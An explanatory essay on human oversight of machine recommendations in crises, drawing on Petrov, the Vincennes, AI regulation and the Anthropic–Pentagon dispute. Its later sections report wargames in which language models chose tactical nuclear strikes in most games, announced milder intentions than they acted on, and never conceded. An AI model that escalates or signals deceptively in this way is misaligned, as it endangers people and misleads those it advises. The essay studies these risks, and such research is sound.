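# Governing machine recommendations in a crisis: whether people can do it and what it requires

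## What it means to govern a machine's recommendation in a crisis

A decision-support system is software that analyses information and recommends an action, which a person may accept or reject. Hospitals, banks and police forces use such systems, and armed forces increasingly do too. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes several military systems already in use. Ukraine's Delta pools data from battlefield sensors and offers recommendations. The American Maven Smart System picks out likely targets, and US Central Command reportedly used it in the war against Iran to get information to senior commanders in minutes rather than the hours or days it once took. Some decision-support systems run on machine learning and others apply fixed rules written by a programmer, but people under pressure can trust either kind too much.

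Autonomous weapons and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks such as sending messages or changing files) act by themselves, while a decision-support system has no effect until a person acts. The difference often depends on what the makers have connected the software to. The same image-recognition program can propose a target to an officer or steer a missile into it.

### Approval, veto and delegation

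Human approval means that a person must agree before anyone carries out the recommendation. For example, when a bank's software recommends refusing a loan, a loan officer has to sign the refusal, and when a targeting system recommends a building to strike, a commander has to approve the strike.

Supervision with a veto reverses the default, so the machine goes ahead unless somebody stops it. A car with driver assistance steers and brakes while the driver watches the road, and a Patriot air-defence battery in automatic mode fires at an incoming missile unless its crew intervenes. This arrangement depends on the supervisor noticing a problem in time. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the EU's data-protection supervisor (EDPS), recounts a fatal crash in 2016 in which a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky.

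Under full delegation, nobody reviews the individual case before the machine acts. A fraud filter declines a card payment in less than a second. The Israeli Harpy drone circles until it picks up a radar signal, then dives on the source without waiting for anyone's approval. People still do some of the governing, either earlier, when they set the rules, or later, when they look at the results.

### What a crisis changes

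A crisis is a situation with high stakes, little time and uncertain information, in which normal procedure is too slow. In ordinary planning, more important decisions get more time. A city may argue for years about a flood barrier because the barrier will stand for a century. In a crisis, officials may have to make an equally important decision in an afternoon or in four minutes. Waiting for better data is one of their options, and sometimes it is the worst.

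The data are also poorer in a crisis. Reports conflict, sensors fail, and the worst-hit places may send nothing. A model may be working in conditions its designers never considered. Some decisions are hard or impossible to undo, such as an evacuation or a missile launch, so the small, reversible steps that software designers like to recommend may not be available. More organisations are involved too. A large flood brings in the water authority, the power company, hospitals, police and perhaps a neighbouring country, each with its own software and its own picture of events, and responsibility shifts between them from hour to hour. All of this makes a fast machine more attractive and its output harder to check.

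An institution that has bought the software but made no other preparations will probably lack authority over the system, and often access to its data. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS paper, Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. When the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review it, Ofqual responded by asking for non-disclosure agreements.

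A shortage of staff is less obvious, because saving staff is often the reason for buying the system. According to Kahn and colleagues, an American army corps used Maven with twenty people to match a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This is a large gain in efficiency, but it also leaves far fewer people who might notice that something looks odd.

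People also need practice with the system and a way to stop it. On the Boeing 737 MAX, automatic flight-control software sometimes pushed the nose down unexpectedly. Pilots had little training on the software or information about it, and they struggled to override it in an emergency. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019.

### Two ways of misjudging a machine

Automation bias is relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. It produces errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss something because the machine didn't flag it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite habit of rejecting a machine's advice when it is right, or more reliable than the alternative. Someone with calibrated trust avoids both by trusting the system as much as its accuracy in the current conditions warrants. Researchers have measured these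 habits in experiments, but the standard illustrations are still two episodes from the 1980s, though neither fits its label quite as well as the usual account suggests.

### Stanislav Petrov, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren went off at Serpukhov-15, a secret command centre near Moscow where Soviet officers watched American missile fields by satellite. A red screen lit up with the word "launch". The duty officer was Stanislav Petrov, a 44-year-old lieutenant colonel. He recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that the computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest". The screen then showed four more launches, and the message changed to "missile strike". Earlier that month the Soviets had shot down a South Korean airliner, and their leaders appear to have feared a surprise American attack.

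Petrov's protocol told him to decide on the basis of the computer readouts. He had several reasons to doubt them. His training had taught him that an American attack would involve hundreds of missiles, as Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, notes, and this was five. An alert had to pass 28 or 29 checks before it reached him, and he found it suspicious that this one had come through so strong and clear. The radar operators, whom the protocol treated as a mere support service, saw nothing. (This last piece of evidence was weaker than it sounds. Radar could pick up a missile only well after launch, so in the first minutes a real attack would have left the radar screens empty too.)

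Petrov telephoned headquarters and reported a malfunction. After 23 minutes without an explosion, he knew he had been right. The satellite had registered sunlight on high clouds as a missile launch. In the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who 'saved the world' recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015), he said he had never been certain.

If he had confirmed the attack because the computer rated it so highly, that would have been an error of commission. An error of omission would have occurred if the satellites had missed a real launch and the crew had dismissed a worried call from the radar station because the crew's own panel showed no warning.

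Sources disagree about how much depended on Petrov. The BBC article treats Soviet retaliation as almost certain had he passed the warning on. Pavel Podvig, a researcher on Russian nuclear forces, told Korducki that the alert travelled up the chain of command automatically, that Petrov could neither approve nor stop a launch, and that "nobody would've launched anything based on that information". A confirmed alarm might have led to a preliminary command, which, according to the London policy institute Chatham House, would have readied the chain of command for a launch order. Podvig says the order itself would have come only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general, told the Associated Press that the leadership would have waited for radar confirmation.

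The two specialists differ on what Moscow would have waited for, but both say further checks stood between Petrov and a war, and both know the Soviet system in far more detail than the popular version of the story reflects. The account that remains is more modest but still useful. Under the procedure, an officer was supposed to believe the machine, but he knew enough from other sources to doubt it, and he reported his doubt. Petrov himself thought chance had played a part. He was the only one on his team with a civilian education, and he believed any of his colleagues would have raised the alarm.

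### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. The plane was an Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai. Seven minutes after takeoff, the Vincennes shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people aboard.

The ship's Aegis radar and combat system recorded on tape what the consoles displayed and which buttons the operators pressed. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) is therefore unusually detailed. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, could compare the crew's memories with the tapes, and in places the two differed greatly.

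The trouble began with a transponder reading. Aircraft answer a radio query with a code, and some types of code come only from military aircraft. The airliner sent a type that any aircraft can use for the whole flight. But the sailor responsible for identification had aimed his query at the airliner as it left the runway, and the device did not follow it, so for almost 90 seconds it kept querying the area around the airfield. A military aircraft on the ground there most likely answered with a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and the sailor announced an F-14.

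Nearly everything afterwards seemed to confirm it. The aircraft was heading for the ship and did not answer warnings, probably because its pilot was busy with the climb and not monitoring the emergency frequency. One officer jumped up and said it might be a commercial flight. Captain Will Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge this, and the gun battle went on. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, judged the same aircraft to be no threat, but his job was easier because it was not coming towards him.

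About 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire, a crewman began reporting that the aircraft was descending. The tapes show it climbing the whole time, past 12,000 feet. Rogers's chief adviser on air defence could have checked this on the console in front of him but passed the report on instead. He later testified that data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" whom he knew to be reliable. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, meaning that a person under stress unconsciously distorts new information to fit the story already in mind. Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and forty seconds after he first heard of a possible threat.

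Kahn and colleagues cite the case as an example of algorithm aversion, writing that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and the crew rejected this output. The US Department of Defense inquiry does not support that. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the inquiry that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of an aircraft. The system did have a steadily rising altitude and a transponder code that fitted an airliner. Operators could read both on their own consoles, but the large screens that Rogers was watching could not display altitude in real time.

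The crew, then, mostly failed to look at data, which is different from rejecting advice. The first mistake was closer to the opposite of aversion, automation bias, because an operator took a stray reading from a device at face value. Aversion best describes the air-defence adviser, who preferred what his colleagues said to what his own screen showed.

The senior officers who reviewed the case also disagreed about how much the false altitude reports mattered. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the last one "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted it, reasoning that an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have attacked, and that Rogers would have had to treat any unidentified aircraft on that course as a possible enemy. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the ship's system alone. The tapes cannot settle this because they don't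 show how Rogers weighed one report against another. The reviewers were also American officers judging an American ship, and they did not have the flight recorder or the wreckage, which they had to request from Iran.

### Approval and effective oversight

Rogers sought a superior's agreement before firing. When the aircraft was 28 miles away, the Vincennes told the regional commander, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, that it meant to fire on an approaching F-14 at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away, and asked whether he concurred. Less agreed, and told the ship to warn the aircraft first. He was on another vessel with no usable live data link, so he could not have verified anything he was told. Fogarty judged his answer correct given the information he had, and perhaps it was. The request came from a crew rather than software, but it illustrates a common worry about machine advice, which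 is that a senior officer may approve a recommendation without being able to detect an error in it.

Less gave human approval, but effective oversight requires more. The person approving must have the time, information, skill and authority to reject a wrong recommendation, and must do so often enough to matter. Less had the authority but not the information. Petrov's case was nearly the opposite, because he knew enough to doubt the alert but his protocol did not allow him to. He received a reprimand a few days later for mistakes in his logbook.

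Human approval can also become little more than a formality. From 2017 the police in Durham, England, used a program that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the program. The EDPS paper advises organisations whose staff rely this heavily on recommendations to treat the system as if it were acting autonomously. That seems a sensible default, although frequent agreement alone proves little, because people who usually follow an accurate tool may be using it well. How often they catch its errors is a more useful measure, but few institutions can report it without having tested for it.

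Most of the work that turns approval into effective oversight has to happen before a crisis begins. An institution first decides which decisions a machine may influence. It tests the machine under the conditions in which people will use it, and trains those people to accept good advice and reject bad. During the crisis, somebody has to check recommendations as fast as they arrive, and be able to stop the system and switch to a fallback mode, a rehearsed way of doing the task without it. When several agencies are involved, they need to know who is in charge. Governments need working contacts with allies and rivals, and the public needs to be told what is happening. Afterwards, someone has to answer for what went wrong, which is difficult to ensure. In the Vincennes case, Fogarty recommended no action against anyone, Crist issued a letter of censure to the air-defence adviser, Crowe advised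 against the letter, and the Secretary of Defense told Crist to withdraw it.

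## Deciding beforehand which decisions a machine may shape

Officials need to settle before a crisis what part a machine may play in each decision. Once the crisis starts, they won't have time to debate it, and tired people will use whatever software is already in front of them.

Sorting decisions makes more sense than sorting systems, because one system usually informs several decisions. Flood software may recommend whether a town should evacuate and which roads people should take. Officials can redirect traffic but can hardly take back an order to leave. The town might therefore accept the software's advice on roads but decide on the evacuation without it.

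### Four questions about each decision

Officials need to know how much time they have between receiving the recommendation and the last moment when acting on it would still help. They also need to know where the deadline comes from, because an institution can remove one that it imposed itself. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, distinguish an inherent shortage of time, as when a missile is already in the air, from an induced one, as when superiors press their staff to keep pace with the software.

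Reversibility is a matter of degree, and it usually runs out. Police can turn cars round until the road behind them fills up.

Planners should count the damage from wrongly rejecting the advice as well as from wrongly following it. They should also look at the worst plausible error, because they can't judge it well from a high average score. If a warning system reads the sky once a minute and wrongly reports an attack once in a million readings, it will raise a false alarm about every two years, since a year has 525,600 minutes. If nobody attacks during those years, every alarm will be false, even though the system is right 99.9999% of the time.

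Whether a person can verify the advice independently is the hardest of the four to judge honestly. Someone must be able to reach the answer without relying on the machine, in the time available. A second screen showing data from the same sensor does not count. Admiral Less had no independent way to check the advice when he approved the Vincennes's request to fire.

It also matters whether anyone can find out afterwards if the advice was right. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) contrasts advice on going to war with cryptography. When a code fails, the enemy reads the message and acts on it, so the failure can come to light. When a machine advises a government to start a war, nobody can learn what would have happened otherwise. A government therefore cannot build up a record of how well such advice performs and trust it accordingly, as a city can with its flood software.

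If an independent check can be finished before the decision is due, a machine can recommend and a person can approve. The check should be stricter where the possible harm is greater or harder to reverse. If the check takes too long, approval is only a formality, and the institution has to find more time, build a faster check, restrict the machine to gathering evidence, or keep it out. Where the possible harm is small and easy to reverse, the institution can also act on the advice and review the results later.

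An institution that has bought a system can still decide not to use it. Assaad and Williams (2026), in *Technology and tactics*, recommend a safety review by trained experts that may end in a decision not to proceed. If the experts approve the system, they name the events that would require a new assessment. An approaching conflict seems an obvious choice, since a model trained on peacetime data may misread an adversary's movements. But hardly anyone will convene experts at that point, so the reviewers have to consider crisis conditions in the first review.

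### Evacuation routes, a fixed target and a missile warning

The table applies the four questions to three decisions. The entries are judgements, and planners who know local conditions might change some of them.

| Decision | Time available | Reversible? | Harm if wrong | Independent check | Machine's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing evacuation routes | Usually hours | Partly, until roads fill | People trapped on the road or left behind | Cameras, patrols, road engineers | Recommends routes for an official to approve |
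| Striking a fixed site | Usually days | No | Civilian deaths, escalation | New imagery and other intelligence | Proposes sites, which analysts confirm separately |
| Responding to a missile warning | Under 30 minutes | A launch, never | Nuclear war, or no response to a real attack | A different type of sensor, perhaps late | Presents evidence and recommends no response |

The business-ethics scholar Santoro points out in *If human oversight fails, how can we build AI systems that don’t?* that errors in routine traffic management are visible, spread out and often reversible. Errors in evacuation routing share these features only in part. A wrong recommendation may send a line of cars towards a flooded underpass, but an officer there can report the water, and police can send later cars another way. Waiting is dangerous too, because the other roads may flood in the meantime. A city can reasonably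 let software recommend routes if somebody has seen each road within, say, the past hour. In a fast wildfire, with ten minutes to spare, nobody can inspect the roads, and the city would do better to use routes that people have rehearsed.

A fixed site, such as a weapons depot, will normally still be there tomorrow, so analysts have time to check it. The check matters because nobody can undo a strike, and the building's use may have changed since it was entered in the database. Analysts can look at fresh imagery or compare the address with a list of schools and hospitals. A commander could let a machine propose such sites but approve only those that analysts have confirmed using material the machine did not supply.

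But a decision can change category while it is being made. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes an invented case in which software gives analysts a ranked list of targets, with confidence levels and estimates of civilian harm. New intelligence then suggests that the chosen target is about to move. An analyst asks for options that use only the forces already in position, and the revised plan involves a munition with a larger blast radius. The commander and a military lawyer must now weigh the target's escape against greater harm to civilians, with much less time to decide. One sensible rule would be for an approval to lapse whenever the target, the weapon or the deadline changes.

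A nuclear missile typically takes less than thirty minutes to arrive. Supporters of AI in early warning expect faster processing to give leaders more of that time to think, but Amoroso and colleagues doubt it. Because even a rare mistake could start a nuclear war, somebody has to check every alarm, and the check may use up the time the machine saved. If software identifies a launch four minutes sooner but people need five extra minutes to confirm it, leaders have one minute less to think. Researchers trying to fool AI systems have also found errors that a person would easily avoid. Operators often cannot see why a system reached its answer, which slows the check further.

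This argument is about time, and it does not show that modern software would do worse than the Soviet computer of 1983. A better program might well have recognised the sunlight on clouds that the computer mistook for a launch. A government could get some of that benefit by letting software flag a possible launch and show which sensors agree, without proposing a response, and then waiting for a different type of sensor to confirm the launch. A government can wait if its forces can survive a first strike, and having such forces is probably a better way to gain time than faster software.

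An alarm also leads to smaller decisions that need to be classified separately. Waking the head of state does little harm. Bombers sent into the air can in principle be recalled, but the other side can see them and may react. The major nuclear powers seem to agree that people must decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but they have not ruled out machine help with detecting launches or even selecting a response.

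### What current rules cover

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, which requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. It covers both weapons that select and attack targets without further human action and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected. It does not cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. A program that picks targets for an officer to approve therefore falls outside the directive, even if the officer approves every one, although a missile that picked the same targets itself would be covered. Rosen and Anderson-Samways think policymakers have neglected such software because they presume that a system which only advises leaves human judgement intact.

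One proposal is for the Pentagon to extend the directive to make a named person in the chain of command accountable for each engagement, require operators to review every machine-generated target at each stage, and require the software to keep readable records of its reasoning. The review requirement is the least convincing of the three, because it adds approvals without evidence that reviewers would have time for them.

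They also want lawyers to review the software as a "means or method of warfare", a category that the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions lists alongside new weapons. (The United States has not ratified the protocol.) Such a review looks more promising because it comes before use, but the reviewers must determine whether using the system would break international law in some or all circumstances. Müller and colleagues, writing about software that advises on going to war, argue that nobody can determine this conclusively, because nobody can fully predict how an AI system will behave.

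The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates civilian AI by level of risk. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The high-risk list includes safety components in road traffic management and systems used to dispatch emergency services. It does not name evacuation routing, so whether the Act covers it would depend on how regulators read those entries.

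The Act excludes systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national-security purposes, so Article 14 would not apply to purpose-built software for the strike or the missile warning. A system on the high-risk list can also be exempt from the high-risk requirements if it does not materially influence decisions, for instance because it only performs a preparatory task. A supplier might claim this exemption for software that only makes suggestions, but the claim would be weak if staff followed the suggestions nearly every time.

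Under the Act as adopted, Article 14 was to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to AI in already regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. An agency planning around Article 14 therefore needs to confirm the current date for its kind of system.

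### Whether human approval works as a safeguard

Rules of this sort assume that putting a person over a machine makes the machine safer. Ben Green, a researcher on government algorithms at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 such policies and disputed this assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argued that research on how people use algorithms suggests people mostly cannot do what the policies ask. They follow wrong advice, and when they override the machine they often make the decision worse. He also objected that the policies make faulty systems look acceptable. An agency can defend a doubtful algorithm by pointing to the official who signs off on it, and that official takes the blame when it fails.

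Before an agency adopted an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review the case democratically, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. Much of Green's evidence comes from civilian settings such as courts, where staff have far more time than a missile-warning crew. Shorter deadlines should strengthen his first objection. His remedy is harder to apply to armed forces because they will not publish how they would respond to an attack, though a parliamentary committee could examine the evidence in private.

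Santoro would also move the effort to an earlier stage, but into the design of the software. He prefers fixed limits chosen in advance to overrides under pressure. Suppose a police dispatch system sends too many patrols to minority neighbourhoods. If officers correct its recommendations one at a time, the cause remains in the training data and in the designers' choice of what counts as risk, and each correction has side effects elsewhere. Santoro applies the same reasoning to knowledge that people don't usually give the machine. Officers looking for a suspicious white van may rely on the time of day or an odd way of driving. He argues that if such cues are regular enough to guide officers, designers can and should put them into the model.

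Petrov's reasoning in 1983 is a useful test of this. He expected a real attack to involve hundreds of missiles, and a programmer could have written that expectation into the software. A rule that discounted small attacks would have given the right answer that night, but it would also have dismissed a real attack by a few missiles. The designers had evidently not foreseen the sunlight that set off the alarm. Designers guard against the errors they imagine, and a crisis tends to bring others. An institution also can't count on the software to recognise an unfamiliar case and hand it to a person. The EDPS paper lists this among the false assumptions about automation, since many systems have no mechanism for it. Santoro's scenarios are invented, and he still wants managers to monitor results. His argument supports setting limits early, but it is a weak reason to drop approval.

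Amoroso and colleagues would keep human approval and define what it must involve. They start from "meaningful human control", an idea campaigners developed for autonomous weapons to separate real control from a token role, and extend it to software that only advises. A decision-maker must be able to judge whether the machine's picture of the situation is accurate, form an informed view of its recommendation, estimate the likely effects of acting on it, and filter out bad advice. To make this possible, they propose software that slows people down at high-stakes moments, a clear division of responsibility, and training in scepticism. They would like a treaty or, failing that, rules in national doctrine and military manuals.

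This gives officials a standard for judging their own arrangements. But software can slow people down only when there is time to spare, as there is with most fixed targets. The paper's argument about checking time suggests that leaders often could not meet the standard during a missile warning. If so, extended human control implies keeping machine recommendations out of the decision about how to respond, which is a stronger conclusion than the paper's.

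There is also a case for letting machines advise on the use of force, largely because people may decide poorly in a crisis without them. Leaders may be frightened and short of sleep. A 2023 handbook from the US Army's Center for Army Lessons Learned warns that commanders begin to leave out important guidance as an operation goes on. It also allows a staff with very little time to develop only one course of action, which the commander often chooses by intuition. Software could compare many more, accounting for terrain, weather, supplies and enemy forces, and might find one that a tired staff had missed. It could also alert commanders to their own fatigue.

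All this is plausible but very hard to test. Assaad and Williams point out that a realistic trial may be impossible until leaders have made the decision and seen the consequences. They also cite a wargaming study by Wong and colleagues (2020) in which AI systems interpreted human signals of deterrence poorly, which made escalation more likely. A narrower role for the machine would avoid much of the difficulty. It would not recommend whether to fight, but it could add options or list facts that count against the one leaders prefer, since people can check facts.

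### The supplier or the state

The supplier of a model may want to set its own limits, and in 2026 this led to a court fight between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance.

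After months of negotiation failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a national-security supply-chain risk under two laws in March 2026, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Hegseth argued that the company's restrictions could compromise military operations, and he and President Trump accused it of endangering American lives with ideological posturing. Anthropic replied that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights.

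The courts have split. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of the designations, calling it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She also blocked a government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order barring military contractors from doing business with it. Under her ruling, the Pentagon may still stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*), but it may not punish Anthropic for refusing its terms.

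On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026).

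The request still appeared to be pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon had been replacing the software, as Vincent (2026) reported in September in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

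The judges have been deciding how far the government may go against a supplier that refuses its terms. Who should set the limits is a separate question, and each side has a reasonable claim. A supplier knows much about how its model fails, but it sees little of the operation and does not answer to voters. The state has the authority and the responsibility. Yet "all lawful purposes" is a loose limit where the rules leave out systems that only recommend. Anthropic's two exceptions did not close that gap either, because neither would stop a model from recommending a target to an officer who then approves it. Before a buyer depends on the software, it can at least insist that the supplier put its restrictions in writing, including what the software will do when it reaches one.

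### When optional advice becomes the default

This step most often fails when a rule makes the advice optional but staff come to treat it as the decision, as happened with the Durham police and their reoffending scores. This can happen without anyone ordering it. An officer who wrongly overrides the software takes the blame personally, while one who follows a wrong recommendation can blame the software. Amoroso and colleagues think this discourages people from overriding it. Following the advice can then be safer for an officer's career, even if the officer often doubts it.

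Incentives set by superiors can make this worse. Amoroso and colleagues cite investigations by two news outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, into Israeli targeting software in Gaza. Unnamed sources told the reporters that the software had raised output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day, and that superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. One source described spending about 20 seconds on each person the software had marked, only to check that the target was male. By the same accounts, the software was wrong in roughly 10% of cases. The Israeli military has said that its analysts examine targets independently. If the sources are right, commanders themselves created the shortage of time, and reviewers had little chance to use their formal power to reject targets.

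The change can also begin with software that an institution approved only for sorting evidence. Somebody adds a ranking to save time, and staff start with the top entry and often read no further. The software now makes recommendations, although nobody has reviewed it for that purpose.

Before a crisis, managers can look for signs that a machine's advice is no longer optional in practice. One sign is that officials must give written reasons for rejecting the advice but not for accepting it. Another is a performance target that counts approvals. A falling rejection rate is harder to interpret because the software may have improved, so managers need to compare it with the error rate in tests. They can also ask staff to make some of the decisions without the machine. The advice is no longer optional if staff can't do this, or if the unit has cut the posts that used to do the work.

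## Testing a machine adviser before relying on it

Managers can compare their staff's rejection rate with the software's error rate only if somebody has measured that error rate, preferably in crisis-like conditions. A supplier's overall accuracy figure is a poor substitute. Suppose flood software makes 1,000 recommendations in a year, 980 on ordinary days and 20 during a flood, and gets ten wrong in each group. It is 98% accurate over the year but wrong half the time during the flood. An institution also needs separate figures for false alarms and missed dangers, because a needless evacuation causes different harm from a missed flood.

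Real crises are rare, so testers must adapt past events or invent new ones. Famous events make poor tests for a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because its training data probably includes how they ended. Testers can avoid this problem by changing the places, dates and outcome. Experts won't agree on a right answer to some questions, such as whether a government should threaten force, so for those testers can measure only what the software tends to recommend and whether it recommends the same thing twice.

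They also need to know what changes the advice, which might include a deadline or the wording of the question. If two duty officers describe the same flood in different words and get opposite advice, at least one of them has bad advice.

Stale or missing data can mislead a machine adviser. If a river gauge breaks and the network keeps sending its last reading, the software may calculate that the river has stopped rising. A district that makes no emergency calls may be safe or may have lost its telephones. Testers can take a case the software has answered correctly, freeze or remove one input, and run it again. A good adviser would name the faulty input and either lower its confidence or decline to recommend anything. The main 2026 studies of language models in crises did not test this, so an institution will probably have to produce the evidence itself.

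### Language models in a nuclear crisis game

Some of the most detailed public evidence on deadlines comes from a tournament described in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. Three language models played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, based loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models met six times and each model played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

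On each turn, a model assessed the situation, its opponent's credibility and its own judgement, then forecast the opponent's next move. Finally, it chose a public signal of its intentions and an action, and the two did not have to match. Both sides moved simultaneously, so neither could see the other's move before choosing its own.

The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional war to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave them only a verbal description of each action, but scored the actions on a scale that ended at 1,000. The side that chose the higher-scoring action generally gained territory in proportion to the difference in scores, and a large enough lead won the game. A nuclear-level action also had a 5–15% chance of turning into a more extreme one. Only the model that had chosen the action was told that the escalation was accidental.

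Twelve games had a deadline in the scenario, and the other nine could run for up to 40 turns. The table's win counts exclude games between copies of the same model. "Tactical" use means using nuclear weapons on the battlefield, and a "strategic" threat means threatening a full-scale nuclear strike.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Tactical nuclear use | Strategic nuclear threat | All-out nuclear war |
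|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 36% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 29% | 7% |

GPT-5.2 changed the most when games had a deadline. Without a deadline, the highest action it took in a game had a median score of 175, roughly the level of nuclear posturing. With a deadline, the median was 900, above an explicit threat of a strategic strike. In one game it showed restraint for 18 turns. Its opponent, Gemini, then predicted a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's record of not following through. On the last turn, GPT-5.2 chose a large campaign of tactical nuclear strikes "strictly limited to military targets", which the accident rule turned into all-out war.

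At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. Three games reached all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents raised lesser nuclear actions to the maximum. Nuclear moves seldom worked as deterrents, since the opponent de-escalated after only 25% of them. Signals were also unreliable. Claude's mild actions matched its signals 84% of the time, but its actions in the middle of the escalation scale were harsher than announced 70% of the time.

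Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender. No model chose any of them in roughly 650 choices, though models that were losing sometimes reduced the violence. The mildest action any model chose was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices.

The rules explain part of this. Concessions were at the bottom of the scale, so a side that made one would normally lose territory, and no outcome let both sides win. Some prompts described the model's opportunity as one that "may not come again", and the profile of one of the two leaders described him as dramatic and tolerant of risk. But the rules can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself for 40 turns under the same scoring and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling.

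The deadline result also needs careful reading. The deadlines limited the number of turns but gave the models no less time to compute. They made a loss final, with no later turns in which restraint might help. If GPT-5.2's six wins had fallen at random among its twelve games against other models, all six would have landed in the eight deadline games about 3% of the time. This suggests that deadlines mattered, but Payne acknowledges that the deadline scenarios also differed from the others in their stakes. He advises testing a model both with and without time limits, which seems right even if the effect turns out to be smaller than it looked.

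All three developers have since released newer models, and nobody seems to have repeated the tournament with them. The figures describe the early-2026 versions and may be wrong for any model an institution would buy today.

### What other studies found

Payne's work followed two studies from 2024. In one of them, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues ran wargames among invented nations. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the language models escalated, meaning they raised the intensity or scope of the conflict. Some models entered arms races, which in rare cases ended in nuclear use. The escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

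Lamparth and colleagues, in *Human vs. Machine*, gave language models and national-security experts the same scenario of a crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. Payne describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) quotes milder wording from the study, which says that model responses "can be more aggressive and significantly affected by changes in the scenario". The comparison matters because neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people play or answer the same scenarios as the models. Without a human baseline, nobody can tell whether a model that threatens force in a fifth of its answers is more reckless than a group of officials would be. Evidence from 2024 models cannot answer that question for current ones.

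Jensen and colleagues, from a Washington research institute and the company Scale AI, did the closest later work, though it is not a replication. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy and asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, to recommend a course of action for a named state. They produced 9,514 prompts by changing the state and adding sentences, and gave each model every prompt five times, with the options in random order.

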